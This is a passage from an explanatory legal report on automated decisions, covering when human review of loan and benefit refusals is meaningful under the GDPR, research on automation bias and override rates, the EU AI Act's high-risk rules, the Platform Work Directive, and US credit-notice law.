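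The lender probably could not rely on the manager's choice of cut-off as human involvement in each refusal. In the ICO's draft, a business that chooses which payment cards to accept has made a human decision, and its system merely applies the rule. The ICO distinguishes this from a lettings platform whose system evaluates a person's history and behaviour before allowing or blocking a lease. A credit score resembles the lettings system.

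The ICO is stricter about profiling than the statute's neutral wording requires. It points out that profiling is often complex, which makes an outcome harder for a reviewer to explain or challenge. On this view, a lender with a more complicated model must do more to show that its officers can disagree with the model.

The draft guidance was still unfinished in November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it among the office's forthcoming work. The ICO must also produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Once that code is final, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

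The ICO's inquiries suggest that many organisations would struggle to meet the draft criteria. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO gathered evidence from 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Employers described their recruitment tools as decision support, but the ICO found that often no person was meaningfully involved, so more safeguards applied than the employers had in place. Evidence from 30 employers cannot show how common the problem is across the economy, but it does show that an organisation can be mistaken about its own process.

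### How people respond to wrong advice

Experiments can show whether reviewers notice errors, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

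The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% and 46% correctly. Experience helped considerably, which supports the legal emphasis on competence. But even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong, although all the radiologists could see the complete image and had full authority to disagree.

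The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some had a system that discriminated by gender, while others had one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

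Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased with the fair system, though still influenced by their own prejudices. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

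This result is awkward for the legal criteria because a reviewer may have the authority to reject a recommendation and know a great deal about lending, yet still miss discrimination that appears only across many files. Refusing one woman's application may look reasonable. Seeing the pattern requires comparing how the system treats similar men and women, which is hard for an officer who reviews applications one at a time.

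Other experiments give less reason to think that people defer to machines more than to other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second study, they followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third study, with civil servants, did not replicate that finding. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, so officials may have been unusually wary.

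These studies suggest that how people review a system's output depends largely on the task and on what they have recently learned about the system's mistakes. Experiments leave out some pressures of ordinary work, such as a queue of waiting files, and participants know they are being studied.

### When officials overrode the score

Some working officials do catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child protection hotline see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with those the model should have produced.

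The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they had other information, including what the caller had said, and could notice when a score did not fit it. This evidence from real cases strongly supports the requirement that reviewers consider all the relevant data.

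A second study of the same hotline found that staff judgment also helped when the software was working correctly. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between its investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20%. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9%. They considered each family's situation more broadly and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limits.

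Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm.

All of these judges were meaningfully involved in the legal sense, because they had authority and used it. The test under Article 22 and its UK successor is whether a person had a real part in the decision, and that person does not have to be right. A rule that encourages human involvement can therefore produce worse decisions in some settings. There may still be reasons other than accuracy to involve a person, such as giving the applicant a chance to explain unusual circumstances.

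Benjamin Green made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The policies also gave governments a reason to adopt flawed tools, since an official could take the blame when something went wrong. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and letting the public review that justification.

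The Allegheny studies show that oversight can work. They fit Green's proposal better than they fit a general requirement for a human reviewer, because they show only what one group of officials could do in one system. A lender that wanted to rely on them would need similar evidence about its own staff.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors EU institutions, has taken a similar position. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that just including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing harmful outcomes. It rejects several assumptions, including that a supervised system involves no automated decision-making and that operators have the authority to decide. In one of its examples, summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, advisers could formally override a system's classifications,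 but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and organisational pressure often prevented them from doing so effectively.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known figure on hasty review comes from an investigation of the US health insurer Cigna for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a system called PxDx, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. If the two did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to refuse.

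According to internal records that the journalists obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors must have been approving refusals in batches.

Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx used simple technology to match codes and speed up payment for routine, low-cost services. It also said that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. That may be a fair defence of using software for such claims, but it does not explain what the doctors contributed. If the matching was simple enough to need no medical judgment, Cigna could have said openly that software had refused the claim.

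In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in federal court in California in July 2023, patients argued that their insurance plans required a medical director to determine whether treatment was medically necessary, and that an algorithm had done so instead. In March 2025 the court dismissed some claims but let others proceed. Cigna read the plans as requiring only a doctor's sign-off on the algorithm's result, but the court found that this reading conflicted with the plans' wording. At that stage a US court assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

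The patients relied on their insurance terms, whereas a European claimant might have relied on Article 22. But as in the dispute over Uber's risk team, they had been promised a human judgment in writing, and the company offered a signature as proof that it had taken place.

### What a low override rate can prove

The available evidence is rarely as stark as Cigna's records. More often, it is the override rate, the proportion of recommendations that reviewers reject. In Poland, employment office clerks could change the category a computer had assigned to an unemployed person, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015).

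A low rate is easy to misread. Suppose that two banks each review 1,000 recommended refusals and override ten:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Errors that officers corrected | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that officers missed | 0 | 90 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |

The rate at which officers override a model does not show how well they review its recommendations, because it also depends on how many errors there are to find. A bank with an accurate model and attentive officers can have the same override rate as a bank with a poor model and officers who miss nine errors in ten.

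A long run without overrides is more informative, but only with an estimate of the model's accuracy. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and an officer catches every error, the chance of no overrides in a day of 300 files is about 0.2%, so such a day would be suspicious. If only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 74%, and a day without overrides is normal.

In early advice from 2019, the UK regulator said that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and also could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Those reviewers' decisions might count as solely automated, whereas routine agreement alone was only a reason to look further.

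An organisation can test its reviewers by inserting files with known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch, as the mammography researchers did. It can also ask a second group to judge a sample of files without seeing the recommendation, or check how often people who challenge a refusal succeed. If half of them do, the first reviewers are probably missing many errors, though people with strong cases may be more likely to challenge a refusal.

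Lenders learn whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. A lender could estimate how often it wrongly refuses people by lending to a small random sample of applicants who score below the cut-off. Without a test like this, a lender is partly guessing when it says that officers rarely override the model because the model is rarely wrong.

The significance of the override rate also depends on the legal test. Under SCHUFA, a very low rate supports the argument that the score determines the outcome. Under the human involvement test, careful work by the officers should count in the lender's favour, however rarely they disagree with the score. The Austrian ruling of September 2025 brought the two tests closer together by treating the advisers' real power to depart from the score as a reason to find that the score was not decisive.

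### The officer with 300 files a day

The loan officer's average of 96 seconds per file assumes an eight-hour day without breaks. If breaks and meetings take up one hour, the average falls to 84 seconds. That is 70 times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent, but in that time the officer has to open the file, read it, consider anything unusual and record the result.

An average of 84 seconds may still reflect a sensible division of time. Suppose 240 of the applicants score above the cut-off and the officer spends 20 seconds confirming each approval. That leaves about five minutes and 40 seconds for each of the 60 recommended refusals, which may be enough for a simple loan. The lender's logs could show whether the officer works this way. If the officer spends 84 seconds or less on each refusal, the lender will find it much harder to argue that anyone studied the refusals.

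The effort needed to disagree also matters. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but overriding it requires a ten-minute written justification, ten overrides would take 100 minutes and leave the officer about 66 seconds for each of the other 290 files. An officer with a daily target therefore has a reason to agree, even if the lender's policy allows officers to disagree freely.

The criteria in WP251 and the ICO's draft lead to these questions about the officer:

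| Criterion | What the lender would need to show |
|---|---|
| Authority | The officer can approve a loan below the cut-off without a penalty or an impractical procedure |
| Competence | The officer knows what the model measures, what it leaves out and where it tends to fail |
| Relevant data | The officer opened the applicant's documents and could consider facts that the model did not use |
| Timing | The officer finished the review before the system sent the letter |

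Timing is the easiest of these for the lender to show, since the letter goes out only after the click. The lender may also be able to show authority and competence. The EDPS's *Checklist on Human Intervention of ADM* (2026) suggests that the training include exercises based on known failures and instruction about the tendency to trust a system too much. It also calls for reassessing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because an officer trained on the old model may look for the wrong mistakes.

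The lender is most likely to fail on the relevant data, because an officer who sees only a score, a recommendation and an accept button has no basis for disagreeing. Given the 84 seconds and the lack of any sign that the officer opened the application, a court that followed the Amsterdam ruling would probably regard the click as symbolic and the refusal as solely automated. In the EU, the lender would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22. In the UK, it could keep the process if it used no sensitive data and did not rely on recognised legitimate interests, but it would have to tell applicants about the automated refusal and let them contest it.

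The lender could instead give the officer fewer files. If the system approved clear cases automatically and the officer reviewed only the 60 recommended refusals, the officer could spend seven minutes on each in a seven-hour day. The lender could use part of that time to phone applicants whose documents did not match their scores and give them a chance to respond, which Uber's drivers never had.

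## How do the EU AI Act and the Platform Work Directive treat decision support?

If a lender's officers have time to study each refusal, those refusals may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the lender's scoring model will still fall under the EU AI Act. The Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Apart from bans, its strictest rules apply to systems it calls high-risk, and a system can be high-risk even if it only makes recommendations. The Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through apps, also covers software that supports decisions, and it requires that a human make some of those decisions.

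### Classification by purpose

The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes both recommendations and decisions, so it covers software that advises as well as software that decides. It excludes some simple programs, such as those that only follow rules written entirely by people. A lender using a scorecard written entirely by people could therefore make a solely automated decision under the GDPR without using an AI system.

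Whether an AI system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk purposes in eight areas, among them education, employment, public benefits and law enforcement. One entry covers evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score. Another covers recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Neither entry mentions who takes the final decision. (A separate route covers AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law.)

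The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to apply the list. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission planned to adopt one by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy. The final version will not bind courts.

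In the Commission's view, human involvement cannot change a system's classification because it does not change the system's purpose. One of the draft's examples is a tool that ranks job candidates for recruiters, who can override its rankings. The tool is high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the recruiters' choice. For decisions about existing workers, such as promotion or dismissal, the draft includes cases where a person formally decides but "significantly relies" on the system's output.

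The provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use. It defines the system's intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not protect the provider if its advertising promotes a high-risk use. A customer can also change the purpose. For example, the draft places tools for dividing customers into marketing groups outside the credit entry, but a lender that buys such a tool and uses it to screen loan applicants takes on the provider's duties.

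This approach avoids the timing problem in the SCHUFA judgment, where a score's status depended on how the agency's customers later used it. A provider has to classify its system before anyone uses it, and can do so without knowing how often lenders will follow the score. The drawback is that the Act can impose the same duties on a recommendation that users often reject as on one they always follow.

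### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that has a listed purpose but does little of the work of deciding. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The Commission's draft gives examples of tools that do and do not qualify:

| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt under this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | A tool drafts a job description from the tasks and qualifications a recruiter has set | The tool works out the necessary qualifications itself |
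| Improving finished human work | A writing assistant clarifies a manager's completed promotion report without changing the rating | A system checks a person's decision and offers a substantially different one |
| Detecting deviations from past decisions | A system compares officials' completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for quality control | A system infers criteria from earlier decisions and proposes a new assessment |
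| Preparatory task | A system shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | A chatbot answers the official's legal questions about a particular applicant's eligibility |

A narrow procedural task might be converting files, sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates. The task stops being narrow when the system makes a value judgment. For example, software that files a visa applicant's papers into folders can qualify, but not if it also labels some papers "less useful", since that could affect what an official reads.

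The second condition requires a person to have finished the work and reached a result. The system may then refine that result, but it may not replace it or change anyone's rights or economic position. The European Commission notes that legislators chose the word "improve" rather than "review". A second opinion therefore does not qualify, even after a careful human assessment.

The third condition leaves more room for influence, because the system's findings may lead a person to replace the original assessment. Under the draft, a person must already have completed the assessment, the system may only compare it with past decisions, and any change must follow proper human review. The reviewer has to consider the factors behind the original assessment as well as the discrepancy the system found. A provider relying on this condition therefore has to judge how much review is enough, much as a controller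 does under Article 22.

The fourth condition depends on how close the system's task comes to the final decision. Giving an official general information can be preparatory, but making a specific recommendation or evaluating the case cannot, because the draft regards it as playing "a decisive role". This is a strong presumption, since hotline staff in Allegheny County often departed from a risk score and in some cases were right to do so. But a provider has no such evidence about future users when it classifies a new system, so a rule that required it would be hard to apply.

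Some of the draft's examples are less convincing. It exempts a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, because the official must also review the relevant information in the reports. An official with many cases to decide has an obvious reason to read only the summary, and anything it omits could then affect the result. The exemption also depends heavily on required human involvement, although the draft warns elsewhere that a provider cannot exempt a system simply by adding such a requirement.

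### Material influence and profiling

The general rule in Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act's preamble describes such a system as one that does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

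Under the Commission's draft, a system qualifies for the exemption only if it meets at least one of the four conditions. The phrase about material influence is a guide to interpreting those conditions narrowly and does not create a separate exemption for systems with only a modest influence. A lender's software supplier could not obtain an exemption merely by showing that officers overrule its model in a third of cases.

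A system can influence a decision without recommending a refusal. In one example, a system flags benefit applications that may be fraudulent, and an official investigates each flagged application. The draft treats the system as high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay or suspension of payments, even if the official finds nothing wrong. Annex III expressly excludes fraud detection from its credit entry. A bank's fraud detector therefore falls outside that entry even if the bank also uses its output to assess creditworthiness, though it may affect an applicant just as much.

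Providers also cannot avoid classification by splitting a system into parts. If several components together materially influence decisions about individuals, the Commission would assess them as one system. A document sorter that would be exempt on its own may lose its exemption when it feeds a model that ranks applicants.

A system with a listed purpose is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. This rule removes the exemption from many of the systems that matter most to applicants. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their reliability, health or economic situation. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict their behaviour would be.

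A system that profiles someone other than the applicant also cannot be exempt. The draft describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. Such a tool might qualify under the third condition, but this one also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, so it profiles them and does not qualify.

Because systems that profile people are excluded, the exemption is mostly useful for clerical tools. Some of these are still important, such as a system that checks whether a lawyer applying for a job belongs to the bar. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority can reverse the classification, and can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

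### Oversight and the right to an explanation

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system should be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

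These requirements resemble the GDPR's criteria for meaningful human involvement, but the Act still applies to a decision when the deployer meets them. Competent oversight is one of several duties attached to a high-risk system, so a deployer that provides it must still meet the others.

The Act also does not generally require a person to check each decision. A lender could automate its refusals and have trained staff monitor the system, if the oversight was effective and the refusals met the GDPR's conditions. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per file or a proportion of errors that staff must catch. Benjamin Green's objection that a company may appoint overseers without showing that they can do what the law expects therefore still applies. The Act at least makes the provider share responsibility, since a system that does not show the reasons for its output may be impossible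 to oversee well.

Two other duties directly benefit the affected person. Article 26 requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that the system is in use. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The person does not have to prove that the decision was solely automated.

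A person has this right only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not entitle anyone to a new decision. It also does not cover exempt systems, so a provider that wrongly exempts its own product could deprive people of an explanation until an authority corrects the classification.

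Article 86 is also hard to apply when one organisation runs the system and another takes the decision, as in the SCHUFA case. In one of the draft's examples, a credit agency deploys a scoring system and sends the scores to a lender, which decides whether to grant loans. The scoring system is high-risk, but Article 86 gives a right against a deployer that takes a decision, and here the agency is the deployer while the lender decides. A court could treat the lender as a deployer too, or apply the SCHUFA reasoning and treat the agency's score as a decision. If it did neither, the applicant would have to rely on the GDPR for an explanation.

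### The loan refusal under the AI Act

This gap does not arise in the loan example because the lender uses its own model. If the lender developed the model and trained it on data about past borrowers, the model is an AI system and the lender is both its provider and its deployer. The lender uses it to evaluate people's creditworthiness, which is one of the purposes listed in Annex III.

Whether the credit entry applies could still depend on the kind of loan. According to the European Commission's draft, the entry covers access to essential services, including ordinary loans, mortgages and credit card limits, but not loans to companies or special loans such as those for travel or leisure. A court might reject the exclusion for travel loans, because the entry itself refers only to people's creditworthiness and doesn't distinguish between reasons for borrowing.

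For an ordinary personal loan, the lender has no realistic route to an exemption. The model recommends refusal in a particular case, so its task is not preparatory. It also predicts whether someone will repay, which is profiling, and that alone is enough to rule out an exemption. How the officer works makes no difference to the classification:

| How the refusal happens | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply |
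|---|---|---|
| The system refuses without an officer | Applies | The model is high-risk and the applicant can request an explanation |
| The officer clicks without studying the file | Probably applies | The same |
| The officer studies the file and refuses | Applies only if the score itself counts as the decision | The same, if the refusal was still based on the score |

The officer's 96 seconds per file would matter to a regulator assessing the lender's oversight. Article 26 requires the lender to give the officer the training, authority and support to oversee the system. An officer with 300 files a day may have the training and authority but lack the support, if support includes enough time. The lender might answer that other staff oversee the model by checking samples of its results. That could satisfy the AI Act while leaving each refusal solely automated under the GDPR.

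The AI Act would help this applicant most where the GDPR is weakest, because the lender's duties would not depend on whether the officer's click was meaningful. The lender would have to tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system, and explain the role of the score and the main reasons for the refusal. But the Act would not give the applicant a right to have someone reconsider the application, so the applicant would still need Article 22's safeguards or some other law for that.

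### When the high-risk rules begin

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

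One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. By then they had produced one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the rest.

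An applicant refused a loan in December 2026 therefore cannot yet use these rules. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, but it depends on the classification in Article 6, which does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. Until then, the EU rules on automated credit decisions come mainly from the GDPR.

The Act exempts most systems in use before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's draft, written before the amendment became law, puts the cut-off at 2 August 2026. It also gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply, even if the design stays the same. A private lender could therefore have a reason to keep using an old model, although a model trained on outdated data may make more mistakes.

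### Decisions that platforms must leave to people

The AI Act also covers software that manages workers, including self-employed people who find work through a platform. In the first of two examples in the Commission's draft, a food delivery app suggests areas where demand is likely to be high. The system is not high-risk, because couriers can ignore the suggestions without getting less work later, and the platform keeps no record of who ignores them.

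In the second example, a tutoring platform calculates a performance score from student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality. If a tutor's score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, the system suspends the tutor's account for a month, and continued low ratings lead to permanent closure. The system is high-risk, but the AI Act alone would not prohibit the automatic suspensions if the platform met the Act's requirements.

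The Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024 as Directive 2024/2831, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent. The tutoring platform could use its score to identify accounts for review, but a person would have to decide on each suspension.

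The Directive's other protections do not depend on whether a human took the decision. The Directive defines automated decision-making systems as those that platforms use "to take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers, such as decisions on pay, access to assignments or working time. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists the main rights as information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a chance to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

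Under the Directive, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. If the platform restricts or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. These rights cover self-employed workers as well as employees.

Under these rules, the drivers in the Amsterdam case could have demanded reasons and a review without first proving that the involvement of Uber's risk team was symbolic. Even if the team had really decided to close their accounts, the software had supported those decisions by raising the fraud signals.

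But the Directive does not fully solve the problem of token review. A platform might have an employee click to confirm every account closure its system recommends, then claim that a person made each decision. The Directive requires the people who oversee these systems to have the competence, training and authority to override them, and protects them from dismissal for doing so. It does not specify how closely someone must examine an account before closing it, so courts may have to rely on the same kinds of evidence as under the GDPR.

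Most workers cannot yet rely on the new rules, because a directive generally takes effect through national legislation. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three countries that had adopted the required laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by the countries listed with a Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About half of the other states were debating legislation, and France was still drafting its own.

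The states that missed the deadline risk fines, but fines do not immediately help a worker whose account has been closed. Under settled EU case law, a worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. If a platform closed a courier's account in France this week, the courier would have to rely mainly on French law and the GDPR.

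## How does US credit law deal with automated refusals?

In the United States, a lender must explain a refusal to the applicant whether an officer or a model made the decision. This duty comes mainly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending that Congress amended in 1976 to require reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, implements the Act through rules called Regulation B. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, adds duties when a lender uses a credit report. Neither law makes the duty to notify applicants depend on how much work an officer did, but the lender's method affects which reasons it must give.

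### A duty that starts with the refusal

Regulation B requires a notice after an "adverse action". The CFPB's definition of this term does not mention people or software. It includes refusing to lend substantially the amount, or on substantially the terms, that someone applied for. Closing an account usually counts too, as does refusing a request for a higher credit limit.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the result. A refusal must be in writing, unless the lender handles very few applications. The lender must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days.

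The officer's 96 seconds in the loan example could determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied, but they don't affect this duty. The lender owes the applicant reasons because it refused the loan. The refusal letter is enough to show that the duty exists, so the applicant doesn't need the lender's override rates or the officer's activity logs.

The duty can arise before a formal application. If someone only asks about a mortgage, but the lender evaluates their information and tells them it would refuse because of a past bankruptcy, the law treats this as refusing an application. The same reasoning would presumably apply if an eligibility checker on a lender's website gave this answer.

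The Federal Reserve explains that the FCRA requires a separate notice when a lender refuses credit "in whole or in part" because of information in a consumer report. The FCRA therefore applies even if the report contributed only a little to the refusal, unlike the French rule of 1978 for banks, which depended on the word "sole". The lender must send the notice whether or not the refusal was automated, so the duty also applies when an officer refuses a loan based on a printed report.

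In its FCRA notice, the lender must also state that the credit agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. Congress therefore assigned responsibility differently from the court in SCHUFA, which treated an agency's score as a decision. An American lender could not have sent OQ back to the agency for an explanation, because the ECOA requires the lender to give its own reasons.

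### Validated models and "judgmental" systems

Regulation B distinguishes between methods of assessing applicants, but not between people and machines. It gives special treatment to scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The developer must base such a system on data about creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, design it to assess creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business needs, and validate it by accepted statistical methods. The lender must recheck it periodically.

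US credit law calls any method other than a validated system "judgmental", even if it is fully automated, so an officer's intuition and an untested AI model fall into the same legal category. The category mainly affects how a lender may use age. A validated system may use age to predict repayment, provided that being 62 or over does not count against an applicant, while a judgmental system may consider age only to assess some other relevant element of creditworthiness.

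The official commentary on Regulation B also explains where a lender's reasons must come from:

| How the lender refused | Source of the reasons |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed the scoring stage | The factors in the score |
| A person assessed the application without a score | The factors that person actually reviewed |
| The applicant passed the scoring stage but failed a person's assessment | The factors the person reviewed, even if the score included them too |
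| The score fell in a middle band, and a person then assessed and refused the application | Both the score and the person's assessment |
| A rule required automatic refusal, for example after a bankruptcy | The factor that triggered the rule |

The commentary does not fit untested AI models well. It requires reasons from a judgmental system to relate to what "the person making the decision" reviewed, but a lender may use an untested model to refuse someone without human review. Under the general rule, the lender's reasons must still accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored.

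A lender must still explain a refusal when a person is involved in it. In the loan example, an officer who merely clicked to confirm the refusal added no reasons, so the lender should take the reasons from the model. But if the officer opened the file, found a large undeclared debt and refused the loan mainly for that, a letter listing only the model's factors would omit a principal reason. Because the lender's system sends the letter automatically after the click, officers need some way to record their reasons first.

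### From a score to a notice

Suppose the lender's model adds up points for five factors and the cut-off is 200. The applicant has 168:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants just above the cut-off | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 62 | 75 |
| Debts compared with income | 30 | 48 | 52 |
| Length of employment | 25 | 33 | 50 |
| Time at current address | 35 | 32 | 33 |
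| Recent credit applications | 38 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 168 | 205 | 245 |

The commentary accepts various ways of choosing the principal reasons and describes two. The first compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, and the second with all applicants. Under both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. Payment history ranks first under either method, but the next largest shortfall is in debts (18 points) under the first and in length of employment (25 points) under the second. A lender that gave only two reasons could therefore give different ones for the same refusal, depending on its method. Listing all three avoids the problem, and the commentary advises only that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

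If the lender had also used a credit report and a score from an agency, the main part of its letter might read:

> We have refused your application for a personal loan of $8,000. Our main reasons were your payment history, your debts compared with your income, and your length of employment. We also used a report from Example Credit Agency, which gave you a credit score of 612 on a scale from 300 to 850. The factors that most lowered that score were late payments and high card balances. The agency did not make our decision and cannot explain it. You can request a free copy of your report from the agency within 60 days and dispute any errors in it.

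The full letter would add contact details, the date of the credit agency's score, a notice about the ECOA's ban on discrimination and the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender. The letter needs both lists of factors because the credit agency's list explains only the score of 612, and the lender also counted length of employment, which that score did not include.

A refusal letter that said only "your score was too low" would be unlawful, because Regulation B expressly treats failure to reach a qualifying score as an insufficient explanation. Everyone below the cut-off could receive that same sentence, and it would not help any of them find a mistake. If an applicant's record included late payments by someone with a similar name, the applicant would at least know where to look if the letter cited "payment history".

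A lawful notice can still leave out a lot. The commentary lets a lender write "length of employment" without saying that the applicant's employment was too short, and the lender does not have to reveal the points, the cut-off or what would have changed the result. The explanation the CJEU required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could be fuller than such a notice, but an American applicant can get reasons without first showing that there was an automated decision.

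### The circulars on complex models

Choosing the reasons for a refusal is fairly easy when a model adds up points, but much harder when it combines hundreds of inputs and the effect of each depends on the others. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defence.

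The circular quotes court rulings and a 1976 Senate report on the purpose of the notices. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal accurately have a reason not to discriminate, and applicants who receive an accurate explanation can improve their finances or correct a mistake.

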